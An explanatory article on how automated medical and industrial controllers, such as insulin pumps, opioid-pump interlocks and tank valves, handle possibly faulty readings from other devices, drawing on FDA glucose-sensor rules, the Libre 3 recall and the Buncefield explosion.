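# Reliance on sensor data from other devices: how an autonomous system should weigh inputs that may be wrong

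## Machines that act on readings from other devices

Many automatic systems act on measurements from other devices. An insulin pump may set its dose from another company's glucose sensor, and a plant controller may open a valve because of a level reading sent over a network. The sending device, or source, measures something and transmits the reading to the receiving system, which is the machine or program that acts on it. Since the receiving system cannot inspect the source, the safety of its actions depends on how it weighs readings that may be wrong.

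Each reading comes with very little other information. In OpenICE, an open-source research system for connecting hospital devices, the data recorder stores five fields per data point, according to OpenICE's *Supervisor Demo Applications Manual*: a random string that identifies the source device, the name of the quantity, an instance number (for devices with several sensors of one kind), a time and a value. None of these gives the date of the last calibration or shows whether the sensor is still attached to the patient.

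The identifier can refer to software rather than an instrument. One OpenICE application takes the breathing waveform from a monitor, computes its own respiratory rate with an averaging time of up to 100 seconds, and can publish the result to the network as a new device. Other applications, including one that can stop a drug pump, can then read this slow average, which looks much like a direct measurement.

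A machine that reads its own sensors is in a better position than one that reads other devices, mostly because its maker knew the sensor beforehand, having chosen it, tested it with the controller and written the maintenance schedule for both. Even where many companies supply the parts, as in aircraft, somebody usually has that knowledge. Hatcliff, King and colleagues, in *Rationale and Architecture Principles for Medical Application Platforms*, point out that a prime contractor assembles the whole system before delivery and answers for its safety. The hospital platforms they propose have no such contractor. Clinical staff attach devices at the bedside and start programs, which bind to devices "with which they may have never been tested". Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat assuring the safety of a system that its users put together as the basic open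 problem of the field. The hospital network that connects the parts, often a patchwork that has grown over decades, can also delay or lose messages.

### How a reading reaches its receivers

The older way to connect a sensor to a controller is a dedicated wire. Networked systems often use publish-and-subscribe distribution instead. A source publishes each reading under a topic, such as heart rate, without addressing it to specific receivers, and software between the devices delivers a copy to every receiver subscribed to that topic.

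OpenICE exchanges data using the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial communication standard. *Toward a Safe and Secure Medical Internet of Things* (Soroush, Arney and Goldman, 2016) explains that the publisher and subscriber each state terms, such as a deadline for new data or a level of reliability, and the software compares what one offers with what the other requires before any data flow. The security extension of DDS adds a signed permissions file for each participant, listing the topics it may read and write, so only authorised receivers can subscribe.

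These checks determine which devices may publish data and how promptly it must arrive, but they don't test whether the values are correct. The arrangement also makes it easy to use a reading in ways the device's maker did not intend. For example, an unmodified oximeter designed to alert a nurse can end up controlling whether an opioid pump runs.

The integrated clinical environment (ICE) is a standard architecture for connecting devices from different manufacturers around one severely ill patient. Its parts recur in most designs of this kind:

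- The devices measure or treat. Each has an interface description that declares its data streams, how often they update and which commands the device accepts.
- The network controller carries data and commands, keeps track of which devices are connected and checks their credentials. It does not depend on what the data are for.
- The supervisor runs the applications and keeps them from interfering with one another. Devices never deal with each other directly; an application always stands between them.
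- The data logger records the traffic.

Hatcliff and colleagues, with Lee's group, built a prototype along these lines. Each application declares the devices and response times it needs, and the supervisor does not start the application if the platform cannot supply them. If a device drops off the network, the controller notifies the applications that depend on it. These checks detect missing devices, but a device that stays connected and sends wrong readings passes all of them.

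The logger does not help at that moment either. *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022), the logger standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), compares it to an aircraft's black box. The logger's records help to confirm afterwards that the parts worked as intended, and the standard does not require it to monitor the patient in real time.

ICE is better evidence about design than about practice. The general standard dates from 2009. AAMI reaffirmed it in 2019 as *Medical Devices and Medical Systems*, and the text still states that most acute-care devices are not designed to interoperate. OpenICE describes its applications as experimental.

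### Automated insulin delivery

Patients who use automated insulin delivery (AID) already rely on a machine that acts on another device's readings. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor worn under the skin, reports glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose from those readings, and a pump delivers the insulin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the glucose sensor, the pump and the dosing algorithm in separate categories, so the three parts can come from different companies. FDA (2022) defines the sensor category as monitors that transmit glucose measurements reliably and securely to other devices, including automated dosing systems. The algorithm is an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", which the FDA defines as a device that calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose and commands a connected pump to deliver them. According to MedTech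 Dive, the first devices in the three categories were Dexcom's G6 sensor in March 2018, a Tandem pump in February 2019, and Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm in December 2019.

One reason for splitting the system up is that it leaves less to review. Before these categories existed, Hatcliff and colleagues complained that a manufacturer had to seek approval for every possible pairing of interchangeable devices. Four sensors, three algorithms and five pumps make 60 combinations but only 12 components. Reviewing components is far less work, but it depends more on each component's specification, including the accuracy rules that a glucose sensor must meet.

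The choice of devices is still narrower than at an ICE bedside, because FDA's database entry for such a controller limits it to a compatible pump and a compatible monitor. The boundaries between the parts also vary by product. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, according to a clearance letter from FDA (2025), the algorithm sits on the wearable pump and sets delivery from recent CGM values in automated mode; in manual mode it is off. In February, FDA (2026) cleared a Medtronic function for predicted low glucose under the same controller category.

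Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that when FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned of wrong calculations, of delayed insulin, and of incorrect delivery if the devices lost communication with each other.

### The interlock on an opioid pump

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), a patient presses a button to draw a dose of an opioid from a pump, typically after surgery. Too much opioid suppresses breathing. The pump has programmed limits, but Lee and colleagues note that a patient can still get too much if a caregiver enters the wrong settings or loads the wrong concentration, or if a visitor presses the button for the patient.

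The proposed remedy is an interlock, an automatic function that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, measures heart rate and blood oxygen saturation, and a second monitor measures respiratory rate. Both send their readings to a supervisor, where an application compares them with thresholds and can command the pump to stop. In a set of slides that shares its title with the paper by Hatcliff and colleagues, *Rationale and Architecture Principles for Medical Application Platforms*, the devices are a Nellcor oximeter, a GE respiratory monitor and a WalkMed pump. The OpenICE prototype stops the infusion by default if any device is in a red alarm state or if two are in a yellow one, and the user can change the thresholds.

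Timing matters as much as the thresholds do. Lee and colleagues describe a case study in which an oximeter is the only monitor. The study defines an alarming region of patient states and, beyond it, a critical region where danger is imminent. The researchers used a model of the patient to find the shortest time in which anyone could pass from the alarming region to the critical one. They then checked that this time is longer than the total time needed to take the reading, send it, compute the decision, send the command and stop the motor. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the patient model, which assumed a simple linear relation between drug concentration and vital signs.

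In the basic design, as the University of Pennsylvania's mLab describes it, the pump keeps delivering at its programmed rate unless the supervisor stops it, so a lost reading or stop command leaves the drug running. The group designed a version that stays safe when the network fails. The slides show one way to do this, in which permission to dose expires unless the supervisor renews it.

### A tank and its filling valve

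In an industrial plant, a level transmitter on a storage tank might send its reading, as a percentage of full, to a controller elsewhere on the site. The controller opens the filling valve when the reading falls below 40% and closes it when the reading reaches 80%. The liquid's supplier might own the transmitter while the plant owns the valve, so that neither has the other's maintenance records. A tank is much easier to model than a patient because its level can change only as fast as liquid flows in or out. But overflowing and running dry are both bad outcomes, so neither overfilling nor underfilling is always the safer error.

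### Error, fault and failure

Every sensor has some measurement error, which is the difference between a reading and the true value. Lee and colleagues put the relative error of a glucose sensor at up to 15%, so when the true value is 100 milligrams per decilitre, a monitor of that accuracy could show anything from 85 to 115 and still be within its maker's specification.

A sensor is faulty when its errors no longer match its stated accuracy. It may be stuck, drifting or detached, or it may come from a bad production batch, as in the recall of some of Abbott's Libre 3 glucose sensors. A single reading is seldom enough to tell whether a sensor is faulty, because a healthy sensor sometimes produces a large error and a faulty one is sometimes right.

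A failure occurs when the system as a whole does something harmful or does not do its job. A fault, such as the tank transmitter freezing at 60%, may or may not lead to a failure.

| State of the tank when the reading freezes at 60% | What the controller does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True level 60%, valve closed, nobody drawing liquid | Keeps the valve closed | Correct action, no harm |
| Valve closed, plant drawing liquid | Keeps the valve closed below 40% | The tank runs dry |
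| Valve open, tank filling | Keeps the valve open above 80% | The tank overflows |

The fault is the same in all three rows. In the first row, it could last for days without consequence and would be very hard to notice, because the reading is correct. A separate float switch that shuts the valve at 95% would prevent the overflow in the third row, even with the transmitter still broken.

A system can also fail when its sensors are working correctly. Lee and colleagues note that oxygen saturation can drop so late in respiratory failure that the patient has already been harmed by the time the oximeter shows the drop. Measuring exhaled carbon dioxide gives earlier warning but is more expensive and more invasive.

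### Two opposite mistakes

A receiving system can err by acting on a false reading or by ignoring a true one. Measures against the first error tend to make the second more likely.

OpenICE's opioid application has a checkbox for each vital sign that tells the program to ignore readings of zero. A finger clip that falls off can produce a false zero, which stops the patient's pain relief if the box is unchecked. But when the box is checked for heart rate, the program also ignores a correct reading of zero from a patient whose heart has stopped.

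Lee and colleagues describe an alarm that took the opposite approach. It monitored patients recovering from coronary bypass surgery by applying rules drawn up with nurses to four vital signs together, and it counted a sudden drop to zero as "low" for as long as the drop lasted. The developers ran it on 751 minutes of stored data from nine patients. It was active for 55% of the time that the ordinary alarms were, and it covered nine of the ten occasions on which staff had intervened. That is a large reduction in alarm time with one miss, but with only ten interventions, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower than one in ten.

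People also ignore correct readings, often because they have seen too many false alarms. The slides on medical platforms describe a 49-year-old woman on a morphine pump after a hysterectomy. Staff found her pale and barely breathing a few hours after she left the recovery unit. She later died, and the review pointed to an overdose. The slides add that late detection is not uncommon in such patients because nuisance alarms undermine the monitoring.

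Whether it is worse to act on a false reading or ignore a true one depends on what the receiving system controls. An interlock can stop an opioid pump whenever a reading indicates danger, because a false alarm leaves the patient in pain, which Lee and colleagues consider safe for a reasonable time. No such rule works for insulin, because acting on a falsely high glucose reading can lead to an overdose, and ignoring a true one leaves the patient with high glucose, which is also harmful.

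## How a false reading arises and travels

A reading goes through several stages before a machine acts on it, and each stage has its own faults. A sensing element responds to the patient or tank being measured, and software in the sending device turns that response into a number. The device attaches an identity, a time and a unit, and a network carries the message.

| Stage | Fault | What reaches the receiving system |
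|---|---|---|
| Sensing element | Bias | A normal-looking curve that is always too high or too low |
| | Drift | A slow trend that could be real |
| | Stuck value | A constant value, as from a stable patient or an idle tank |
| | Saturation | A constant value at the end of the sensor's range |
| | Noise | Jumps, some of them too fast to be physically possible |
| Processing in the sender | Averaging | Smooth values in which short events shrink and changes come late |
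| | Filtering | A clean waveform with an altered shape |
| Labels | Wrong patient or tank | Correct readings of something else |
| | Wrong time | Old readings that look fresh, or events in the wrong order |
| | Wrong unit | Values that are wrong by a constant factor |
| Network | Loss | Nothing |
| | Delay | A value that used to be correct |
| | Duplication | The same message twice |

Most of these faults produce data that look normal. Gaps, impossible jumps and absurd values are easy to notice, but detecting the other faults requires more information, such as what the reading should have been.

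### Faults in the sensing element

Many glucose sensors measure glucose through its reaction with an enzyme, and other substances in the body can bias the signal. The direction of the error depends on the substance and the sensor. According to *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, paracetamol makes the Dexcom G4 and G5 and the Medtronic Guardian 3 read too high. Aspirin makes the FreeStyle Libre read too low, while vitamin C can make it read too high. The Dexcom G6 has a blocker that prevents the paracetamol error at doses of up to 1,000 milligrams every six hours. A dosing algorithm that receives only glucose values cannot distinguish a false rise caused by paracetamol from a real rise after a meal.

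Drift is harder to notice because each step is small. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* lists calibration drift and enzyme breakdown among the problems of glucose sensors. A tank transmitter that drifted upward by one percentage point a day would read 30 points too high after a month, yet no two consecutive readings would look odd.

A sensor saturates when the true value goes beyond what it can report. *Characterization of Artifact Influence on the Classification of Glucose Time Series* shows glucose records that run flat at 2.2 and at 22.2 millimoles per litre (40 and 400 milligrams per decilitre), and notes that some of these samples accumulate before the user or doctor notices a problem. A sensor's limit can also be a believable value. In *Advancing tele‐physiology*, a volunteer in an exercise test reached about 80 breaths a minute while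 wearing a chest patch that reports every rate above 42 as 42. The researchers knew about the limit and excluded the last two steps of the test. A program that didn't account for it would have received a steady breathing rate of about half the true one.

Noise is easier to recognise, but removing it can also remove real events. In pulse oximetry, movement and poor contact between finger and probe cause gaps and false values. *Digital oximetry biomarkers for assessing respiratory function* describes one filter that discards consecutive samples if they differ by more than four percentage points per second, on the grounds that oxygen saturation does not change that fast in the body. Another filter treats any saturation below 50% as an error and discards a block of data around it, so it would also delete a real fall below 50%.

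### Compression lows

A temporary fault in a sensor can set off a chain of responses that lasts much longer than the fault. In insulin delivery, this happens with the compression low, a falsely low glucose reading caused by pressure on the sensor. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* counts pressure-induced sensor errors as one of two major faults in such systems, the other being failure of the infusion set that carries insulin into the body. The chain runs as follows:

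1. The patient lies on the sensor, typically while asleep. The pressure reduces blood flow through the small vessels around it, and the glucose level at the sensor appears to fall.
2. The sensor transmits the low value as an ordinary reading.
3. The algorithm reduces or stops the insulin.
4. The patient turns over and the reading recovers. The body has now gone short of insulin, so the true glucose level rises.
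5. A caregiver gives extra insulin to correct the high level, while the pump also resumes delivery. Together these doses can push glucose too low some time later.

The length of the third step depends on the system. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a pump with low-glucose suspension stops its background insulin for up to two hours if the user ignores the alarm. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G can stop insulin earlier because it uses predicted readings. With a low limit of 60 milligrams per decilitre, it can stop insulin at a reading as high as 130 if it predicts a reading of 80 half an hour later. A steep false fall in the readings could therefore stop the insulin before they are low.

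*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes this pattern in a ten-year-old boy over 14 days. The boy used a YpsoPump, the CamAPS FX algorithm and a FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor. His caregivers intervened on 12 of the 14 nights and gave 18 manual corrections for high glucose during the two weeks. After a correction, they often watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes in case his glucose fell too far.

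This is a single case report, and Altnickel presents the cycle as a hypothesis. The report records 14 episodes below 70 milligrams per decilitre and 12 above 250 but does not separate false lows from real ones, so it is unclear how many of the highs began with pressure on the sensor. The boy's glucose control also improved overall during the period.

*What was new at the 2023 American Diabetes Association meeting?* gives better evidence on how often false lows occur. It summarises an analysis of Dexcom data from 268 hospital patients, 17% of whom had at least one false reading below 70. Pressure is only one possible cause. But suspending insulin at low readings does prevent harm. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports fewer moderate and severe lows with this function, and few cases in which overall glucose control got worse. So false lows are a good reason to limit how long a suspension lasts, but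 a weak reason to remove the function.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

A manufacturing fault may persist for as long as the patient wears the sensor, whereas pressure on the sensor ends when the patient moves. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that internal testing had found some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could give falsely low readings. The company traced the problem to one of several production lines. The announcement covered about 3 million sensors in the US, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used.

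FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths reported as of 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class, and the fault has led to lawsuits. In November, Abbott had counted 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none of them in the US. Reported injuries rose by 124 in about six weeks, while reported deaths stayed the same. Part of the rise may be from people reporting older injuries after they heard about the problem.

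These numbers cannot be used to calculate an injury rate, because the injuries come from many countries and the 3 million sensors are only those in the US. A report that associates an injury with a sensor also does not prove that the sensor caused it.

Both notices describe how people may respond wrongly to a falsely low reading, by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. The FDA also tells patients with a connected insulin delivery device how to find the sensor's serial number, so some of the affected sensors may have been controlling pumps. A pump would probably make the same kind of error as a person and give too little insulin. But neither notice gives the number of cases involving connected pumps, so they provide no basis for attributing any of the injuries to automated dosing.

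An earlier recall of the same product, in July 2024, was for the opposite error. Abbott recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors that could read falsely high, according to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, which reports two injuries and no deaths. Applying the same fixed correction to every Libre 3 reading would therefore have made one of the two faults worse.

Patients could check whether their sensor was suspect by entering its serial number on a website. Abbott also advised them to use a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms. The meter is a better check than a second sensor of the same model, which might come from the same production line and share the fault.

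### Averaging and filtering

Even when the sensor works properly, the sending device rarely transmits the raw signal. *Averaging Times for Pulse Oximeter Measurements* notes that oximeters typically average their readings over 2 to 8 seconds, and that the effect of the averaging time has received little attention.

Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 97%, falls to 80% for six seconds and then recovers. A simple average over 2 seconds falls to 80%, and one over 8 seconds falls to about 84%. An average over 16 seconds falls only to about 91%, so an alarm set at 90% does not sound. The oximeter is working correctly in all three cases, but a system that receives only the reading cannot tell which averaging time was used.

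Averaging also delays changes in a reading. OpenICE's respiratory-rate application averages over periods of up to 100 seconds. If a patient breathing 12 times a minute stops breathing, a simple 100-second average still shows 6 breaths a minute 50 seconds later. That delay leaves an opioid interlock less time to stop the pump.

Missing information about these settings has misled recipients of medical data. In one documented case, the electronic record did not properly capture a patient's brief fall in oxygen saturation because the oximeter and the record worked at different time resolutions. The proposed remedy was for the oximeter to transmit its averaging settings with the readings. In another case, a wrong pulse rate entered the record, and no one could check it without the oximeter's waveform.

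In a test with an oximeter simulator, a fall in oxygen took about 8 to 10 seconds to appear in the monitor's data. An anaesthesia record that stored one value a minute could miss falls lasting up to 30 seconds.

Filters can create the appearance of an event, which is worse than hiding one. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and its baseline wanders slowly as the patient breathes and moves. ECG machines remove this wander with a high-pass filter, which suppresses slow components of the signal. But the ST segment and the T wave, the parts of the trace that follow each main spike, also contain slow components. *ECG Signal Quality*, a page from the ECG machine maker GE HealthCare, explains that some filters shift low frequencies in time and can distort the ST segment. Running the same filter forwards and then backwards over the whole recording avoids the distortion.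 This works better for stored traces than live ones, because a receiver of live data can't wait for the whole recording.

In a documented ECG case, a filter setting inverted the T wave. An inverted T wave can be a sign of heart disease, so a recipient who did not know the setting could have misread it as one. The proposed remedy was again to send the filter settings with the data.

It can be hard to tell later which filters a device applied to a recording. A Japanese task force collected 1,524 ECGs with inappropriate automated diagnoses for the *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. It could say only that filters for mains interference, muscle activity and drift may have been on for many of them, because machines sometimes apply these filters automatically. The collection does not show that filtering caused the wrong diagnoses.

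### Identity, time and unit

A correct value can still cause a wrong action if its label is wrong. If a nurse moves a monitor to another bed and nobody updates the assignment, the supervisor receives accurate readings but attributes them to the wrong patient. Testing the sensor would not reveal the mistake. The same mistake may be easier to discover on a tank, because the controller can open an inlet valve and detect that the level it is reading does not rise.

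A related problem arises when device data don't record who did something. Goldman and Whitehead (2016), in *Enabling Medical Device Interoperability for the Integrated Clinical Environment*, describe a demonstration in which a simulated patient received an overdose from an opioid pump. The device data showed the patient's response, and a pump log would show that somebody had pressed the dose button. Only the synchronised video could show that someone other than the patient had pressed it.

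A wrong clock can distort both the apparent age and the order of readings. If a sender's clock is five minutes slow, its fresh readings look five minutes old, and the receiving system may reject them. If the clock is five minutes fast, a reading that has spent five minutes in a queue looks current. When two devices' clocks disagree, an effect can appear to precede its cause. If a pump's clock is three minutes ahead of an oximeter's, a fall in oxygen two minutes after a dose appears to happen one minute before it.

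Hospitals have had little protection against this. In 2015, *Information Technology in Critical Care* reported that there was no universally adopted standard for collecting and synchronising data from different bedside devices. Goldman and Whitehead mention that the White House and standards bodies supported more accurate clock times in the device data sent to health records, which suggests the problem was widely known by then.

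Some unit errors are easier to catch than others. A normal glucose reading of 5.5 millimoles per litre is 99 in milligrams per decilitre, a factor of about 18. If a program took the 5.5 to be in milligrams per decilitre, a simple range check should reject it as too low. Errors are more dangerous when the conversion factor is close to 1, because the wrong value looks ordinary. An imperial gallon is about 20% larger than a US gallon, so confusing the two puts a flow reading off by about 20%.

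### Loss, delay and duplication

Wireless medical monitors lose a lot of data. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* reports substantial data loss among its own patients and cites an earlier study in which wrist-worn devices gave valid data for only 61.5% of the monitored time. The researchers did not monitor the data transfer, so they could only guess at the causes. The sensor might have come off, the device's software might have rejected a poor signal, the battery or router might have failed, or the patient might have walked out of range, all of which look the same to the receiving system.

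The gaps may also follow a pattern. The paper cites a study in which a smaller share of a smartwatch's data was usable when the wearer was active. An average of the values that arrive may therefore describe a resting patient better than a moving one.

A person or program also has to notice when data stop arriving. Patients with implanted heart devices often have a transceiver that passes data from the implant to the manufacturer's server, and the connection on either side of the transceiver can fail. The *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring* calls lost connections one of the most critical and time-consuming problems in remote monitoring, because clinics lack the staff to keep checking every manufacturer's website for transceivers that have stopped communicating. A system that reacts only to abnormal readings will treat a patient whose connection has failed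 as if they were healthy.

Delay is less obvious than loss because the data eventually turn up. *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital* reports that when the hospital introduced digital ECGs, some recordings got stuck in the machines and did not reach the server for review. The hospital solved this by adding wireless equipment to the carts. Software between the devices can also limit the data, and Goldman and Whitehead found that two commercial integration systems restricted which data were available and how promptly they arrived.

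If the receiving program keeps using the last value when readings stop arriving, a network fault looks the same as a stuck sensor. Duplicate messages matter mainly when they report events. A repeated tank level is harmless, but if a message reporting five units of insulin arrives twice, an algorithm could count ten.

### The Buncefield fuel depot

Several of these faults occurred together at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire, England, where a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded. The main source is *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the agencies that regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales. The tank had a level gauge, which control-room staff relied on, and an independent switch that was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically if the level got too high.

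Petrol started flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres, at 18:50 the evening before. At 03:05 the level on the display stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The gauge had alarms at three levels, but all three depended on the stuck reading, so none could sound. The supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before acting. The tank had begun to overflow by 05:37. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the flow rate before a late increase, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered after the display stuck, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

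The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, which could make it seem repaired. At other times they called the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Because staff did not log these faults consistently, the operations manager did not know how often they occurred.

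The independent switch used a different mechanism. As the tank's floating lid rose, it would lift a weight and so move a magnet, which triggered the shutdown. Staff could test the circuit by raising a lever, which simulated a full tank. In normal operation, a padlock had to hold the lever horizontal, because the switch could not work if the lever dropped below that position. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear, and Motherwell's staff installed the switch without the padlock, seemingly because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

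As a result, the switch could pass its periodic test and then stop working when the tester let go of the lever. Nobody in the control room could have detected this from the signal, because a disabled high-level switch gives the same signal as a working one until the tank is too full.

More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and ordered to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

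The two safeguards were less independent than their mechanisms suggest. Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site management oversaw both. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

Other information could have exposed the stuck reading, but the supervisors did not have it in a usable form. Operators elsewhere controlled the pipeline filling the tank, and the supervisors had no access to its flow data. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Evidence also suggests that they were confused about which of two pipelines was filling which tank. They had a single screen for the gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.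 Later versions of the gauging system could compare the level with the filling data and raise an alarm when the level unexpectedly stayed the same.

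## What a sending device says about its own accuracy

A receiving system relies partly on what the sending device and its maker report about accuracy. Before sale, the maker tests a model of sensor and publishes how often its readings were close to the truth. In use, the device may attach a quality flag to each reading, marking it valid, doubtful or invalid. Some devices also compute an uncertainty for each reading, such as plus or minus 12 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The published figures rest on the most evidence, but they stay the same when a particular sensor goes wrong. Flags and computed uncertainties can change, but only if the device detects the problem.

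### The US rule for integrated glucose sensors

The best-documented accuracy requirement is 21 CFR 862.1355, the US rule for "integrated" continuous glucose monitors, which are allowed to send readings to dosing devices they were not designed with. The rule, whose text is in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), requires the maker to compare the sensor's readings with parallel laboratory measurements of blood samples. The study must represent the intended users and the whole measuring range, and the sensor must perform consistently for as long as the patient wears it.

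The table gives the thresholds for adults. Its last column gives one sensor's results, those of the Eversense 365, from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A clinician inserts this sensor under the skin, where it stays for up to a year. FDA cleared it under a neighbouring rule, 21 CFR 862.1357, but the summary reports its results in the same form.

| Sensor reading | Agreement with blood glucose | Share of readings required | Eversense 365 |
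|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | Over 85% | 87.2% |
| | Within 40 mg/dL | Over 98% | 99.0% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Over 70% | 81.9% |
| | Within 40% | Over 99% | 99.4% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Over 80% | 89.3% |
| | Within 40% | Over 99% | 99.8% |
| Whole range | Within 20% | Over 87% | 92.0% |

Each threshold applies to the lower 95% confidence bound of the result, so a sensor that scored exactly 85% in the first row would fail. The rule groups results by the sensor's reading rather than by the true glucose level, which suits a receiving system because it receives only the reading.

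The study must contain no sensor readings below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, and none above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The second error is more dangerous with a pump, which could give insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low. But a study without either error does not prove that they never happen. The Eversense study had about 3,000 comparisons with readings below 70. If the true error rate among these were one in 1,000 and the readings were independent, the study would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

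The rule also limits reversed trends. No more than 1% of measurements may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction. The wording doesn't make entirely clear what the 1% is a share of. Glucose was falling that steeply in only 210 of about 38,400 comparisons in the Eversense study, so if the limit applied to all measurements, a sensor could show every steep fall as a rise and still pass. The limit makes more sense as a share of the steep falls, which is how FDA reports the results. The Eversense sensor reversed 0.5% of those, or one comparison.

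More often, the Eversense sensor missed the fall. In 21% of the steep falls, its readings changed by no more than 1 mg/dL per minute in either direction. The rule does not limit how often this may happen, although the label must describe how accurate the sensor's rates of change are.

The requirements for data gaps and transmission contain no numbers. The maker must show that the sensor has no "clinically significant gaps" that would stop a connected device from working as intended. The maker also needs a detailed strategy for sending readings securely, reliably and in real time, at "clinically meaningful" intervals. But how long a gap must be before it matters depends on the receiving device, and the sensor's maker may not know which device that will be.

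The percentage of readings received doesn't show whether the missing ones were scattered or consecutive. The Eversense system captured 99.9% of its readings. At one reading every five minutes, the missing 0.1% comes to about 105 readings a year, which could be 105 separate gaps that would barely affect a pump or a single gap of almost nine hours. The rule requires the label to describe both the frequency and the duration of gaps.

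A sensor can comply with the rule and still be unsuitable for some uses. FDA has a product code under the same rule for integrated sensors that are not intended for automated insulin dosing. Patients who use these sensors have to control any change in therapy themselves.

### What an error rate of 1% allows

A sensor that reports every five minutes sends 288 readings a day. If up to 1% of them may be off by more than 40%, the patient's pump could receive about three such readings a day. If the true level is 120 mg/dL, a reading 40% too high is 168 and one 40% too low is 72. Both are between 70 and 180, so a simple range check would accept them.

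The effect of these errors depends heavily on their timing, which the rule does not account for because it only counts readings. Over ten days, the same 1% amounts to about 29 readings. If they are scattered, most have a correct reading five minutes before and after, and an algorithm that smooths its input will hardly respond to them. If they are consecutive, the pump receives badly wrong values for nearly two and a half hours.

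Errors are likely to cluster because their causes last for more than one reading. A patient who lies on a sensor may stay there for an hour, and a drug that interferes with the sensor's chemistry may take several hours to wear off.

### From a tested population to one patient

The thresholds apply to readings pooled from many people, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of any one sensor. Suppose 200 sensors in a study each contribute the same number of readings, and one is always off by more than 40% while the other 199 never are. Then 99.5% of the pooled readings are within 40%, which is above the 99% threshold, but the patient wearing the bad sensor gets 288 badly wrong readings a day.

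Confidence bounds on a device's stated accuracy can be too narrow. The Eversense study obtained over 40,000 comparisons from 110 people, and the bounds in FDA's summary are very close to those calculated by treating every comparison as independent. But readings from the same sensor tend to share its errors, so the uncertainty about how the next patient's sensor will perform is probably larger than the bounds imply.

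Stated accuracy also depends on the conditions of the study. All the Eversense accuracy data came from clinic visits on 16 scheduled days over the year, so errors that mostly happen in bed at home, such as compression lows, may be rare in it. The company had not tested the system in people under 18, pregnant women, hospital patients or people on chemotherapy, among others. FDA also reports that tetracycline antibiotics may make the sensor read too low, and says patients should not rely on its readings while taking them.

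Manufacturing can also change after the study. The rule requires controls during production and at release to ensure that the sensors sold meet the specification, but those controls can fail, as they did before the Libre 3 recall. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (Torimoto and Okada, 2026) recommends testing at least three manufacturing lots. That would show how much ordinary lots differ, but it would not catch a fault that begins later.

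Even for sensors that meet the rule, Torimoto and Okada advise patients to confirm readings with a fingerstick in situations such as the first day of wear, rapid changes in glucose and symptoms that don't match the reading. An automated system could recognise the first two from its own data, but it would have to ask the patient to do the fingerstick.

### Mean absolute relative difference

Makers and doctors often summarise a glucose sensor's accuracy with one number, the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). Each reading's relative difference is the gap between the reading and the reference value, ignoring the sign, divided by the reference value. The MARD is the average of these relative differences, so a lower MARD means a more accurate sensor on average.

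The average hides differences that matter a great deal to a dosing algorithm. Suppose a patient's true glucose stays at 100 mg/dL all day. All three of these sensors have a MARD of 10%:

| Sensor | Readings over the day | Likely effect on an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alternate between 90 and 110 | The errors largely cancel |
| B | Always 110 | Slightly too much insulin all day |
| C | 100 for 90% of the day, 200 for the rest | A large overdose within about two and a half hours |

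Sensor C would fail the US rule because 10% of its readings are off by more than 40%. The rule would not distinguish A from B, since it sets no limit on average bias. The percentage bands are better than MARD at exposing large errors, but like MARD, they don't show whether a reading is too high or too low.

Acanfora, Pedone and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mean Absolute Relative Difference (MARD)*, criticise MARD for leaving out the timing, direction and clinical consequences of errors. Their article is an opinion piece, but the example above shows that the objection is sound. They also claim that regulators, including FDA, have kept MARD as the minimum required measure, but the 2022 text of the US rule contains no MARD requirement. FDA does publish MARD figures for individual sensors.

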